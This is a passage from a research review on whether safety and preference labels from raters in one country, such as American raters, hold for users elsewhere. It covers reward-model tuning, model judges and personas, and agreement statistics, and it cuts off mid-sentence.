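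Much of the gain may not have been specific to any country. PRISM includes replies that raters anywhere would mark down, such as an answer about how many slices a cheesecake yields that ended in stray computer code. A model tuned on Canadian comparisons could learn to penalise such replies and then do better in Chile as well. The researchers also repeated the experiment with a larger reward model. Without any national tuning, it averaged 62.6% across the seven countries, slightly more than the smaller model achieved after tuning on each country's own labels. National tuning raised the larger model's average only to 62.9%.

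The differences between countries are also uncertain. The published percentages are consistent with test sets of 281 pairs for South Africa and 122 for Mexico, which would make South Africa's loss about six pairs and Mexico's gain about eleven. A country needed only slightly more than 20 participants to be included, and about 15% of those participants went into the test set, so a few people's tastes could determine whether tuning appeared to help.

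#### Where the country and the general model disagree

Oh and colleagues separately tested the pairs on which a country's raters had disagreed with the general model. The general model scores zero on these pairs by definition. The copies tuned on a country's own labels averaged only 27.4%, so they still gave the general model's answer on nearly three-quarters of the pairs.

The general model misjudged about 41% of the pairs, so answering 27.4% of those correctly adds roughly 11 points to overall accuracy. Since the net gain was only 3.6 points, national tuning must also have lowered accuracy by about 8 points on pairs that the general model had judged correctly. A large minority of the changed verdicts were therefore changes for the worse.

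Some of the remaining disagreement is probably noise. In one Chilean example, a person scored two answers about cheating in exams 94 and 93, and this one-point gap counted as a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues found that PRISM participants sometimes scored an identical exchange 15 or more points apart, so for many pairs with such small gaps, the same person could have preferred the other answer on another day.

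Oh and colleagues' own method reduces the weight of pairs on which the general model strongly disagrees with the raters. When the general model scores the rejected reply d points higher than the preferred one, the pair's weight is

weight = e^(−d/β)

where β controls how steeply the weight falls. With β at 1, a gap of 1.4 points gives a weight of about 0.25. The best version also drops many pairs on which the general model already agrees with the raters, and it averaged 63.4%, or 1.3 points more than ordinary tuning. This can be a sensible way to suppress careless answers, but the formula treats a strongly held local standard in exactly the same way. If Chileans really did reject an answer that most other people like, the method would learn less from their objection the more the general model liked that answer.

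Testing all seven copies on all seven countries would show how much of the gain was specific to each country, though the topics that participants in each country chose could explain some of any difference. The best control would be a copy tuned on an equal number of British or American comparisons. PRISM contains these, but Oh and colleagues left them out because they regard both countries as representing majority opinion.

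### Chatbots tuned on different groups' ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, measured how the choice of raters changes a chatbot's own replies. They had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate replies to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. They then tuned seven language models on ratings from different groups, mostly using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats the chatbot as if it gave each answer the reward

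r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

so an answer earns a high reward if the chatbot has become more likely to give it than it was before tuning. Training adjusts the chatbot until these rewards predict the raters' comparisons through the Bradley-Terry formula.

Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 (about 5 percentage points) higher for emotional awareness than models tuned on conservatives' ratings, and models tuned on White raters' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those tuned on Black raters' ratings. Models tuned on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those tuned on men's. In all three comparisons, the better-scoring models were tuned on the stricter group's ratings. Women had rated the replies more toxic than men had, and liberals and White raters had rated them less emotionally aware than conservatives and Black raters had.

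This is evidence that raters' strictness can affect training even when the final step uses comparisons. Strictness would cancel out if raters compared two replies directly, but Ali and colleagues built the comparisons from ratings of individual replies. A developer who converts such ratings into preferences can't assume that differences in strictness will disappear.

How the researchers handled disagreement made a larger difference than whose ratings they used. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity compared with the untuned models.

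| Treatment of ratings for the same reply | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average them | 0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | 0.158 |
| Use one rater's answer | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

The gap between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote is 0.084, more than twice the difference between male and female raters. The choice between a five-point and a two-point scale (0.044) mattered about as much as the choice of group. If three people rate a reply 5, 2 and 2, the majority vote records a 2 and discards the 5, while the average of 3 partly reflects it. Training only on unanimous ratings gave poor results partly because raters disagreed about roughly 85% of replies, which left few to train on.

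Changing the rating scale, the aggregation method or the amount of data could affect a chatbot more than hiring men instead of women as raters. A fair comparison between populations therefore has to keep all three the same.

The experiment doesn't show how well any model matched its raters' judgements, because GPT-4o-mini, a language model, scored all the outputs for toxicity and emotional awareness. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, but it applied one standard to every group. Black raters may have considered the model tuned on their ratings no less emotionally aware than the other model. Ali and colleagues also had raters in the United States and Germany but did not tune a separate model for each country.

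### Preferences built from national surveys

Collecting comparisons in dozens of countries is expensive, so Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, constructed them from existing answers to a values survey of representative samples in 92 countries. They gave language models a respondent's demographic details and answers, and the models wrote a realistic request for advice, a reply the respondent would presumably prefer and one they would reject. The first release has about 500,000 of these comparisons for 20 countries, based on 100 people in each.

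The researchers used DPO to tune copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each on data from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia or Zimbabwe. They tested the copies against GLOBE, a separate study that scores societies on nine cultural dimensions. One question is whether bonuses should be equal or reward performance. Tuning reduced the original model's distance from the target country's profile by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Telling the original model where the user came from reduced it by no more than 6.3%.

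The main results compare each copy only with its own country's profile, so they raise the same question as Oh and colleagues' experiment. A separate analysis suggests that the copies were not very distinct, because they preserved only about 18% of the variation between the countries' profiles. Copies can move much closer to their targets while barely differing from each other. Suppose the original model scores 3 on some dimension, two countries score 5 and 6, and their tuned copies score 4.4 and 4.6. Both copies are closer to their targets than the original model was, with errors of 0.6 and 1.4. Swapping the copies would change the errors to 0.4 and 1.6, which leaves the average error unchanged.

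Agarwal and colleagues separated general from specific gains for India by also generating the same amount of data from invented personas instead of survey answers. That data reduced the distance by 7.0%, while PLURAL data reduced it by 18.1%. The survey answers clearly helped, though perhaps two-fifths of the benefit was available without them.

The training method, DPO, seems to lose much of the difference between countries. A simple classifier given only the generated preferences could identify which of the five countries a respondent came from 78% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, so the national differences were in the training data. DPO retained only a small part of them, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the preferred replies, retained about 30%. Two countries' labels may therefore differ even if the models trained on them behave alike.

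People in three of the countries also judged which model's reply was more typical of their country's values. They chose the tuned model's reply over the original's 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the result for Brazil could be due to chance. The researchers selected the 36 test questions on which the models' scores differed most, so the preference would probably be weaker in ordinary use.

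### When the candidate replies are too alike

Labels can also appear to carry over because the replies being compared are equally harmful. How much raters care about harm then has no effect on their choice. Groups that differ only in this respect will pick the same replies, and a model trained on one group's labels will predict the other's just as well.

The replies that raters compare may often be too similar to show how their preferences differ. Community Alignment (2025) compared its participants' preferences with replies from 21 language models. Ali and colleagues' summary of the result is that the models' replies varied far less than people's preferences, which limits the differences that a preference dataset can record. If four chatbots all give a cautious answer about whether to defy one's parents, a rater who favours obedience and one who favours independence can only choose the best-written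 version of the same advice. Community Alignment proposed sampling replies that deliberately take different positions, which gives both raters different advice to choose between.

If PRISM replies to the same prompt usually took similar positions, a reward model could predict comparisons in seven countries mainly from the replies' length, clarity and tone. High accuracy in Oh and colleagues' results would then reveal little about values. Similarity between replies is a weaker explanation for Eldagla and colleagues' failure to find individual preferences in Community Alignment, because the dataset's designers tried to make the replies more varied.

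A dataset with more varied candidate replies still needs a varied pool of raters. According to Agarwal and colleagues, PRISM spans 75 countries, but more than 40% of its participants come from the US or the UK and over 65% are white. Community Alignment covers only three non-Western countries. When Agarwal and colleagues tuned a model on its comparisons, the model moved moderately closer to India's GLOBE profile but no closer to Brazil's, even though Community Alignment had more training examples than PLURAL for both countries. Its comparisons mostly concern ordinary assistant replies, where style can matter more than values.

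### Opinions a reward model already has

A reward model starts as a language model, so it can favour some opinions before anyone has labelled its training data. Oh and colleagues measured this by having reward models score the possible answers to opinion survey questions, then comparing the distribution of scores with how a country's respondents had answered. On one question, 79% of Chileans approved of the US re-establishing diplomatic relations with Cuba.

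Similarity to respondents in Chile, Mexico and Canada rose from about 83% with the general model to about 92% after tuning with the researchers' method. For Australia it fell from 82.1% to 81.8%. Training on preferences about chatbot replies thus seems able to change which opinions a reward model scores highly, including opinions on subjects that few of the raters discussed. But a change unrelated to nationality, such as less extreme scores for all answers, could produce a similar rise in all three countries. Comparing the Chilean model's scores with Canadian respondents' answers would help to distinguish these explanations.

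In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, tuning moved the models towards the target countries' views on most dimensions, but their position on equality between men and women hardly changed on average. The researchers suggest that earlier safety training had already fixed that position. If a chatbot does not adopt a country's view, the reason may therefore be a decision by its developer, and more labels from that country would not necessarily change the chatbot's position.

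### Reward models that work in several languages

Testing a reward model in Indonesian after training it on English comparisons can show whether the labels carry over to Indonesia only if Indonesians decided which test answers were correct. If the developer translated the original comparisons and kept the American labels, a perfect score would show only that the model can apply American judgements to Indonesian text.

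Labels from Indonesian raters may provide little evidence about their values if accuracy or fluency decides most comparisons. Almost everyone, in any language, prefers an answer that gives the correct boiling point of water. Testing whether values transfer requires items on which people could reasonably disagree, such as whether a joke about religion is harmful, with labels from the people the model will serve.

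Transfer between languages and transfer between groups of raters can succeed or fail independently. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier work which found that regional models, including ones for Hindi and Arabic, can write the local language fluently yet still reflect American values. In CREHate, all the raters read the same English posts and still disagreed along national lines. If a study changes the language and the raters together, readers can't tell which change caused a drop in accuracy.

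Researchers could separate the effects of language and population by having bilingual Indonesians label the same items in both languages and Americans label the English versions. Comparing the Indonesians' two sets of labels would measure the effect of language, and comparing their English labels with the Americans' would measure the effect of population. However, bilingual Indonesians may be more familiar with American norms than other Indonesians, which would make the second comparison understate the effect of population. Oh and colleagues' Chilean and Mexican data have the same limitation because all their materials were in English.

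### What the experiments can establish

These experiments are good evidence that the choice of raters can change a trained model. Ali and colleagues found consistent differences across seven language models, and Agis Lerner and colleagues found that classifiers trained on labels from different races and age groups performed differently on the same test set. Labels from other populations can make up for a shortage of local ones, as they did in CREHate, which is useful to a developer who can afford only a small set of labels from each new country.

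These experiments are much weaker evidence about how far labels carry over between countries. Only Agis Lerner and colleagues tested models on another group's labels alongside models trained on that group's own labels, and all their raters were American. No experiment made this comparison with preference labels specifically about harm, which theory suggests should carry over best. The models' low accuracy also weakens the evidence, because it makes a classifier trained on a group's own labels easy to match.

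Researchers could fill some of these gaps without recruiting more annotators. They could test the CREHate classifiers against the other countries' labels, which are public. They could also test each of Oh and colleagues' seven tuned models on all seven test sets. The paper reports only the seven of these 49 combinations in which the model and the test set are from the same country.

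## Language models used in place of missing raters

A developer who wants to know whether American labels hold in Egypt needs labels from Egyptians. If none exist, one shortcut is persona prompting, in which the developer tells a language model to respond as a person from a given country or with given values. A developer who has some labels from the target population can instead fine-tune a model on them and use it to label the rest of the data.

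So far, the evidence better supports using language models to choose which items people should rate than using them to supply the ratings.

### Predicting the verdicts of four groups of countries

Saakyan and colleagues directly tested both methods on 7,119 items from D3, CREHate and DICES-990. They had four models predict whether most people in each of the four country groups used in the cultural sensitivity score would call an item unsafe.

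Two of the models, DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B, were trained on the groups' actual verdicts for about 65% of the items. The other two, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, received only a prompt that described the two value dimensions that define the groups (traditional or secular, survival or self-expression) and asked for the verdict of an annotator from each group.

The researchers scored the predictions by F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe items it catches):

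F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A rule that labels every item unsafe has a recall of 1, and its precision is p, the share of items that are unsafe. Its F1 is therefore 2p / (1 + p). The table applies this formula to the published counts for the test items and averages the result over groups.

| Dataset | Groups with labels | F1 of always answering "unsafe" | Did the models beat it? |
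|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | 2 | 0.30 | Yes |
| CREHate | 3 | 0.62 | Yes |
| D3 | 4 | 0.65 | Not consistently |

The success on DICES-990 came against a weak rule, because few of the dataset's conversations are unsafe. On D3, the only dataset with all four groups, every model did about as well as the rule or worse for two of the groups: secular countries that emphasise survival, and traditional countries that emphasise self-expression. The fine-tuned models had only 807 and 1,629 training verdicts for these groups, compared with about 2,800 for each of the others. The prompted models also failed for these two groups, which scarce training data can't explain.

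A model can have a lower F1 than this rule and still be useful, because F1 doesn't count correct "safe" verdicts. In the first of those two groups, about 36% of D3 test items were unsafe, so always answering "unsafe" is right about 36% of the time and has an F1 of 0.53. A model with 55% precision and 50% recall would have a slightly lower F1, 0.52, but would be right about 67% of the time.

The verdicts the models had to predict were also noisy, because some rested on only three raters. If 70% of a population considers an item unsafe, two three-rater panels from that population would reach the same verdict only 66% of the time. The trial compared the models with a fixed rule rather than with a second panel from the same group, so it doesn't show how far they fell below that level of agreement.

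All four models were fairly small. DeBERTa-Large has 435 million parameters and Gemma-3-4B about 4 billion, and the researchers ran the two prompted models at a low reasoning effort. Gemma was not clearly better than DeBERTa, but this is weak evidence about models many times larger.

### Finding the items that groups dispute

Fine-tuned models did better at a more modest task. Saakyan and colleagues took the 485 D3 comments whose cultural sensitivity scores suggest that only one group considers them unsafe. They trained DeBERTa and Gemma to distinguish these from 485 comments that every group considered safe.

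Gemma reached an F1 of 0.72 and DeBERTa 0.71. Flagging every comment would have scored 0.67 on this evenly balanced set, and only Gemma's improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.044). Both models were better at separating unanimously safe comments from unanimously unsafe ones.

Even a small improvement could save a developer money. An F1 of 0.72 could mean, for example, that a model flags 74% of disputed items and 32% of the rest. In a set of 1,000 items with 110 disputed ones, it would flag about 366, including 81 of the disputed ones. Raters would find disputes in 22% of the flagged items, twice the rate in a random sample, but would not see the other 29 disputed items.

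Real datasets are harder because they also contain items that everyone considers unsafe. The models never had to separate those from disputed items, so they may have learned to recognise mild harm instead of disagreement. Consistent with this, models trained to find disputed comments could also pick out unanimously unsafe ones. Saakyan and colleagues interpret this result as a sign that the models have a richer notion of what is unsafe. If such models were used to choose items for raters abroad, many of the items they flag could be ones that everyone agrees are unsafe.

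Training on D3 also did not help the models find disputed items in CREHate or DICES-990, so a developer would probably need labels from several populations on similar material before training such a filter.

### Model judges and raters in 12 countries

Stronger models did well in *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026), a study of how people and models judge a chatbot's behaviour. Five people in each of 12 countries read 31 short texts, mostly conversations, adapted to their country. They marked whether the chatbot fully showed, partly showed or did not show a behaviour such as political bias, implicit stereotyping or encouragement of delusions. In a Filipino example, a user attributes an illness to *usog*, a folk belief. The chatbot rejects the explanation but helps the user record a visit alongside the symptoms, and raters had to decide whether that help endorsed the belief.

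Gemini 3 Flash matched the majority answer in 67.7% of cases. Its weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.631, compared with 0.633 for the more expensive Claude Opus 4.5. Raters from the same country agreed with each other much less, with kappa averaging 0.28 and ranging from 0.10 in France to 0.54 in Nigeria.

A majority of five is less noisy than one person, so these figures don't show that the models understood people better than their compatriots did. Spearman-Brown, a standard formula for combining raters, gives an estimated agreement of about 0.66 between the first panel of five and a second one. By this rough estimate, the best model judges came close to the noise ceiling.

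The design favours the models more than a test of transfer would. Each country's raters judged their own set of texts, so a model could do well by applying one standard everywhere, even if it could not predict how Egyptians and Canadians would judge the same text. Ayad and colleagues say that the model judges understated differences between countries, but they give no figure. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the texts and a reason for each possible answer. Reading the same reasons may have brought people's and models' answers closer together.

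### Items on which Americans and Chinese disagree

*Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less favourable result from a crossed design, in which five American and five mainland Chinese raters scored the same 626 computer-generated images of food, fashion and architecture. Each image came with a question to answer on a five-point scale. The researchers wanted cases such as convenience-store food, which they say Americans associate with low quality and Chinese people associate with fresh, reliable meals.

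Raters within each country agreed well with one another, but the two countries' average scores had a correlation of −0.12. The researchers had chosen many of the items to divide the countries, so the correlation is not an estimate of how often Americans and Chinese people disagree in general.

Six models then scored the images. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, were frontier models at the time, so small model size cannot explain all the results. The table shows the average gap between scores, in points on the five-point scale.

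| Images | Models and American raters | Models and Chinese raters | American and Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 | 2.16 |

In every case, the models' scores were closer to those of a country's raters than the other country's scores were. But a model can achieve this just by giving intermediate scores, without being able to imitate either population. A score halfway between the two countries' would be only 0.69 points from each on American images and 1.08 on Chinese images. So the result gives a developer with only American labels little reason to think a model is the better guide to Chinese opinion.

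The models also made little distinction between the two sets of images, scoring American images 0.16 points higher than Chinese ones. American raters scored the American images 2.20 points higher, and Chinese raters scored them 0.85 points lower.

One reason is that the models rarely used the bottom of the scale. Scores of 1 or 2 made up 6% to 16% of each model's ratings. On the 213 items that Americans scored 2 or lower on average, the models gave a 1 or 2 at most 24% of the time. Chinese raters were more lenient on most disputed items, so avoiding low scores brought the models closer to them. On a set of items where Americans were more lenient, the models' scores might have been closer to the Americans'.

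All six models' scores correlated more strongly with Chinese ratings than with American ones. A uniform threshold shift would not affect correlations, so it can't be the whole explanation. The models' preference labels could therefore be wrong as well as their absolute scores.

#### Personas and examples

Persona prompting helped, but five of the six models told to answer as an American still gave Chinese images scores closer to the Chinese average than to the American one. Claude Opus 4.7, with an American persona and a prompt written in Chinese, matched American raters best on these images, but it was still off by 1.26 points. The best match to Chinese raters was off by 0.68.

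Another remedy is to show the model how members of the target population have rated other items. Lee, Sharma and colleagues put five images with human scores in the prompt, one for each point on the scale. With these examples, the models' scores for Chinese images moved further from those of American raters, even when the example scores came from Americans. Switching between American and Chinese example scores made very little difference. Including a few local labels in a prompt therefore does not guarantee that the model will follow local judgement.

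These questions were about taste, and models may behave differently when they rate harm. All ten raters knew both cultures well, which probably made the two groups more alike than typical Americans and Chinese people are.

### Regional harm scores that come from personas

*CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) used model personas to measure regional harm. The benchmark contains 10,709 prompts for image generators, each describing an everyday scene that has an offensive meaning in one of six regions. At least two documented sources support each meaning, and a native speaker from the region confirmed that each prompt was harmful there. Another 2,648 prompts are harmful in ways people can recognize without local knowledge.

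A language model scored every prompt from 0 to 10 under six personas and also without a persona. Each persona was a cultural anthropologist with a description of the region's history and norms. On the region-specific prompts, the score without a persona was 0.82 points lower than the local persona's. On the general prompts, the two scores were about the same.

This is reasonable evidence that a model without regional context can underrate a harm that local people recognise. The human checks establish, independently of the personas, that the prompts are harmful. The general prompts also make it unlikely that the personas raise all scores equally.

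The 0.82-point gap does not measure how much more harmful people in the region find these scenes, because no panel of ordinary residents scored them on the same scale. An anthropologist may recognise a political code that most residents would miss. A persona's score also can't show what share of a population would object, or where that population draws the line between safe and unsafe. Jang and colleagues describe the personas as a measuring instrument, not a source of ground truth. They report that changes to the instructions, such as telling the model to look for cultural meaning, suppressed the effect, so the size of the gap depends on the wording.

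Adding any persona can also change a score for reasons unrelated to culture. When the researchers rescored an older safety benchmark, health advice averaged 6.8 without a persona, 3.2 with the North American and South Asian personas, and 4.1 with the East Asian one. Because the personas' averages were within 0.9 points of each other, most of the drop may have come from the persona format or the expertise it implied. It is therefore fairer to compare the Egyptian persona with another persona of the same profession than with a model that has no persona.

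### The problem of circularity

Suppose a developer trains a model mostly on American labels, then prompts it to answer as an Egyptian to check whether those labels hold in Egypt. If its answers match the American labels, Egyptians may agree with those labels, or the model may be reproducing what it learned from Americans.

High accuracy does not rule out the second explanation. Suppose American labels match Egyptian judgements on 70 of 100 items. The model gives the Egyptian answer on all 70, and on the other 30 it gives the American answer half the time and the Egyptian answer the other half. It is then right about Egyptians on 85 items, but it also agrees with the American labels on 85, so the developer concludes that 85% of the labels carry over when only 70% do.

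Random errors would have the opposite effect. A model that was wrong about 15% of items regardless of what Americans thought would agree with the American labels on about 64 items:

100 × (0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.15) = 64

Two models with the same accuracy can therefore lead to opposite mistakes about transfer. To tell the models apart, the developer needs to know how each performs on items where Americans and Egyptians disagree, and can't identify those items without labels from Egyptians.

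Companies disclose so little about their raters that it is hard to measure how strongly real models lean towards the people who supplied their labels. In *Jury Duty*, the country where a company developed its model made a difference of only about 0.1 points, and both American and Chinese models were closer to Chinese raters on Chinese images. This is evidence against a simple bias towards the developer's home country, but weaker evidence against circularity, because a company's raters may live elsewhere and Lee, Sharma and colleagues had no access to any model's training data or rater pool.

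### Cost, coverage and filtering

The main attraction of model judges is their low price. Ayad and colleagues paid about $3,000 for the 1,860 human labels in their main round, or roughly $1.60 each. They spent $1,300 on model access for the entire project, in which a model judge scored about 9,100 simulated conversations. At the same price per label, five human ratings of each conversation would have cost about $74,000. The actual cost would probably have been higher, because whole conversations take longer to read.

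Models can also rate more material than any affordable human panel could. Scoring every CuRSE-Bench prompt from seven perspectives takes over 93,000 ratings, and the same method could cover a new region once someone writes a persona for it.

These advantages matter most when a model's mistakes do little harm. If a filter wrongly flags an item as disputed, the developer pays for a few unnecessary human ratings, but if a model judge wrongly predicts that Egyptians find an output harmless, the output gets the wrong label. A filter can also mislead by missing disputed items, so people in the target population should rate a random sample of the items it did not flag.

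## How to test whether a given set of labels carries over

Language models can help choose which outputs to test, but people from the target population still have to judge those outputs. The procedure below uses the example of an American company that has safety labels from American raters and wants to know whether they hold for Indonesian users. The example and its figures are invented.

### Naming the target population and the decision

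"Indonesian users" could mean all adults in Indonesia or only the people who already use the chatbot, who are probably younger and better educated. The company has to choose before it recruits anyone, because raters who represent one group may not represent the other.

It also has to decide how it will use the labels. Training the chatbot to give less harmful answers requires only preference labels, but blocking outputs also requires absolute ones.

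Suppose the company wants to block outputs and worries most about harmful ones that get through. Even a second Indonesian panel would miss some of the outputs that the first called unsafe. The company could therefore decide in advance that American labels may miss at most five percentage points more of these outputs than a second Indonesian panel would.

Without such a limit, a small study can make almost any labels look acceptable. A test on 100 outputs will often find no statistically significant difference even when a real one exists. The company should instead check whether the results rule out a shortfall larger than its limit.

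### Choosing the outputs

If all the outputs come from American conversations, the test will miss problems that arise only in Indonesian ones. The company should draw from both, record each output's source and report the two sets separately. If it has no Indonesian users yet, it can ask Indonesians to write prompts or suggest search terms for local posts, as Lee and colleagues had people do for CREHate.

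The company may also want extra outputs on topics where it expects disagreement, but it then has to correct for them. Suppose such topics make up 10% of real use and 50% of the test set, and that American labels fall short by 15 points on them and by 1 point elsewhere. The plain average is 8 points, but the shortfall in real use would be

0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.4 points

### Recruiting raters from both populations

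Raters from both countries should judge the same outputs, in the same proportions and in random order. For majority votes of five, the company needs at least ten Indonesians per output to find the noise ceiling by comparing two separate panels. Ten Americans per output would also give the American ceiling. With 1,000 outputs, that makes 20,000 labels, which would cost about $32,000 at the price Ayad and colleagues paid.

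Saakyan and colleagues recommend classifying raters by the country where they were born or have lived longest. Classifying by current residence can put recent immigrants in the wrong group, and people with several nationalities may report whichever one earns them the most on a crowdworking platform. The two pools of raters should also get similar instructions and, where possible, come from the same recruitment service.

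Raters should be able to answer "I don't know", which made up about 3% to 7% of the original answers in CREHate. If Indonesians choose it much more often for American outputs than for Indonesian ones, part of the disagreement probably comes from missing background knowledge. The same raters should also choose the more harmful output in each of a sample of pairs, so that the company can compare absolute labels with preference labels.

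A company that doesn't know which characteristics matter can start with a broad pilot. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) suggests having a very diverse pool rate the same items first, then recruiting a narrower pool that varies only in the characteristics that affected the ratings. D3 shows one way to organise such a pilot, with comments divided into sets of 35 and at least 24 people rating every comment in a set.

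#### Repeating some outputs

Each rater should see a few outputs twice, far enough apart that the rater is unlikely to remember the first answer. If Indonesian raters change their answers more often than American raters do, their noise ceiling will be lower for reasons that may be unrelated to values.

As a rule of thumb for these repeats, Ghafouri and colleagues count a difference of up to 15 points on a 100-point scale as consistent and one of more than 30 as inconsistent. On a five-point scale, they count a difference of 1 point as consistent and one of 3 or more as inconsistent. For yes-or-no labels, they recommend looking at how often answers change overall, since a single change is weak evidence about a rater.

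A company can also set its own threshold by having people rate obvious cases twice. Ghafouri and colleagues set it 1.5 to 2 standard deviations above the average difference between the two ratings. If that difference averages 6 points, with a standard deviation of 5, the threshold falls between 13.5 and 16 points. This threshold may be too strict for borderline outputs, because obvious cases tend to get ratings near the ends of the scale, where there is less room to vary.

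### Measuring agreement within and between populations

The simplest measure is the share of outputs on which two panels agree, but this can be high just because nearly everything is safe. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, developed a measure that corrects for chance and compares individual raters from two populations:

κₓ = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

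The observed disagreement is the average difference between two ratings of the same item, one from each population. The expected disagreement is the average difference when the two ratings come from items picked independently at random. For yes-or-no labels, a difference counts as 1 and a match as 0. For scales, the researchers square the gap between the two ratings. If American and Indonesian raters disagree 24% of the time when rating the same output, and their ratings differ 40% of the time when the outputs are picked independently at random, κₓ is 1 − 0.24/0.40, or 0.4.

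The same calculation for pairs of raters within one population gives that population's inter-rater reliability (IRR). Wong and colleagues then divide agreement between the populations by the reliability within them:

normalised κₓ = κₓ / √(IRR of the source × IRR of the target)

A value of 1 means that raters agree across the two populations about as well as they do within them.

Wong and colleagues tested the measure on four million judgements of facial expressions in videos. Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur had labelled the same videos with the emotions they saw.

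| Emotion and cities | IRR in each city | κₓ | Normalised κₓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment, Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

The low agreement between cities about awe mostly reflects how little raters agreed within each city. Contentment is a much clearer case of labels failing to carry over. Raters in Mexico City and in Kuala Lumpur agreed fairly well among themselves, but the two groups applied the word to different faces. High reliability within the source population is therefore no evidence that its labels will carry over.

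Normalised κₓ doesn't show what kind of difference it has found. For ratings on a scale, the formula is equivalent to

κₓ = 2 × covariance of the items' average ratings / (variance of source ratings + variance of target ratings + (difference in overall averages)²)

A uniform threshold shift increases the last term and so lowers κₓ, even if both populations rank the items identically. Suppose ratings in each population have a variance of 1 and an IRR of 0.5, and one population rates everything a point higher. Normalised κₓ falls from 1 to 0.67, while the correlation between the populations' average ratings, corrected for noise, stays at 1. Calculating both is a quick way to tell a threshold shift from a re-ordering.

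Wong and colleagues had not worked out confidence intervals for these measures, but they suggest estimating the uncertainty by bootstrapping, or recalculating the measures on many random resamples of the data. The estimates become unstable when reliability is close to zero, as it is for awe.

#### The group association index

Prabhakaran and colleagues combine the same ingredients in a different way to find out whether a group has a distinctive view:

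group association index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

Davani and colleagues reported this ratio for D3's regions. A value below 1 can arise when a group contains smaller groups with different views.

In DICES-350, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 104 Americans labelled for safety, neither age nor gender alone made a significant difference. But the index was 1.26 for White men and 0.54 for Asian women, and a developer who looked only at gender would have missed both results. The index doesn't show which way a group's labels differ. The researchers attribute the White men's high agreement to their choosing "safe" about three times as often as "unsafe".

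High index values need checking against the two agreement scores used to calculate them. The index in D3 was about 2.2 for people over 50 in the Sinosphere, but their agreement was only 0.14 with each other and 0.06 with everyone else. The ratio is large partly because 0.06 is close to zero.

"Everyone else" is also too broad a comparison group for a test of transfer. If Indonesians agree with Malaysians but not with Americans, an index that combines the two outside groups will understate the problem with American labels. The company should calculate the index with only the source population in the denominator.

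### Comparing the result with mixed panels

The company plans to use majority votes, so it compares panels of five. On the 1,000 outputs, it finds:

- An American panel and an Indonesian panel agree on 79%.
- Two Indonesian panels agree on 84%.
- Two panels that each mix Americans and Indonesians at random agree on 83%.

American and Indonesian panels disagree on 21% of the outputs, but two Indonesian panels disagree on 16%, so the difference between the countries adds only about 5 points. Compared with the mixed panels, the difference is 4 points, a more conservative estimate because mixed panels already contain some of the disagreement between the countries, as they did in CREHate. Both estimates could be too low if American panels are less noisy than Indonesian ones.

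The mixed panels also show whether the gap could be due to chance. Prabhakaran and colleagues use a permutation test, which repeatedly reassigns the raters' backgrounds at random and recalculates the agreement each time. Each rater's labels stay together because one unusually strict rater can affect hundreds of labels, and shuffling the labels separately would treat them as independent evidence.

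If agreement between mixed panels varies by about 1 point from one shuffle to the next, the 4-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only 100 outputs, agreement would vary by about 3 points, and the same gap would be inconclusive.

A 5-point shortfall can still be serious for the company's purpose. The Indonesian panel labels 325 of the outputs unsafe, and the American panel labels 275 unsafe. They disagree on 210 outputs: 130 that only the Indonesians label unsafe and 80 that only the Americans do. The American labels therefore miss 130 of the 325 outputs that the Indonesian panel labels unsafe, or 40%. A second Indonesian panel would miss about 80, or 25%. The 15-point difference is three times the company's limit.

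### Finding the outputs behind the shortfall

The company next divides the outputs by topic. It should choose the topics before seeing the labels, because anyone who searches enough topics will find one with an unusually large gap. To explore, it can search a random half of the data and check the result in the other half.

| Topic | Outputs | American and Indonesian panels agree | Two Indonesian panels agree | Shortfall |
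|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and crime | 300 | 270 | 270 | 0 |
| Medical advice | 250 | 208 | 210 | 2 |
| Insults | 250 | 200 | 205 | 5 |
| Religion and sexuality | 200 | 112 | 155 | 43 |
| All | 1,000 | 790 | 840 | 50 |

Religion and sexuality account for 43 of the 50 outputs in the shortfall. Agreement between the countries is more than 21 points below the ceiling on this topic and less than 1 point below it on everything else.

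The direction of the disagreements narrows down the cause. McNemar's test compares b, the number of outputs that only one panel calls unsafe, with c, the number that only the other does:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

A result above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time if neither panel were stricter. On religion and sexuality, Indonesians alone call 74 outputs unsafe and Americans alone call 14 unsafe, so the result is 40.9. On the other topics, the counts are 56 and 66, so the result is 0.8. In this example, Indonesians are stricter than Americans about religion and sexuality but not about other topics.

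### Identifying the kind of difference

#### A multilevel model for strictness and order

The company can measure both threshold shift and re-ordering with the multilevel model that has a term for each combination of population and item. For a rating on a scale, it is

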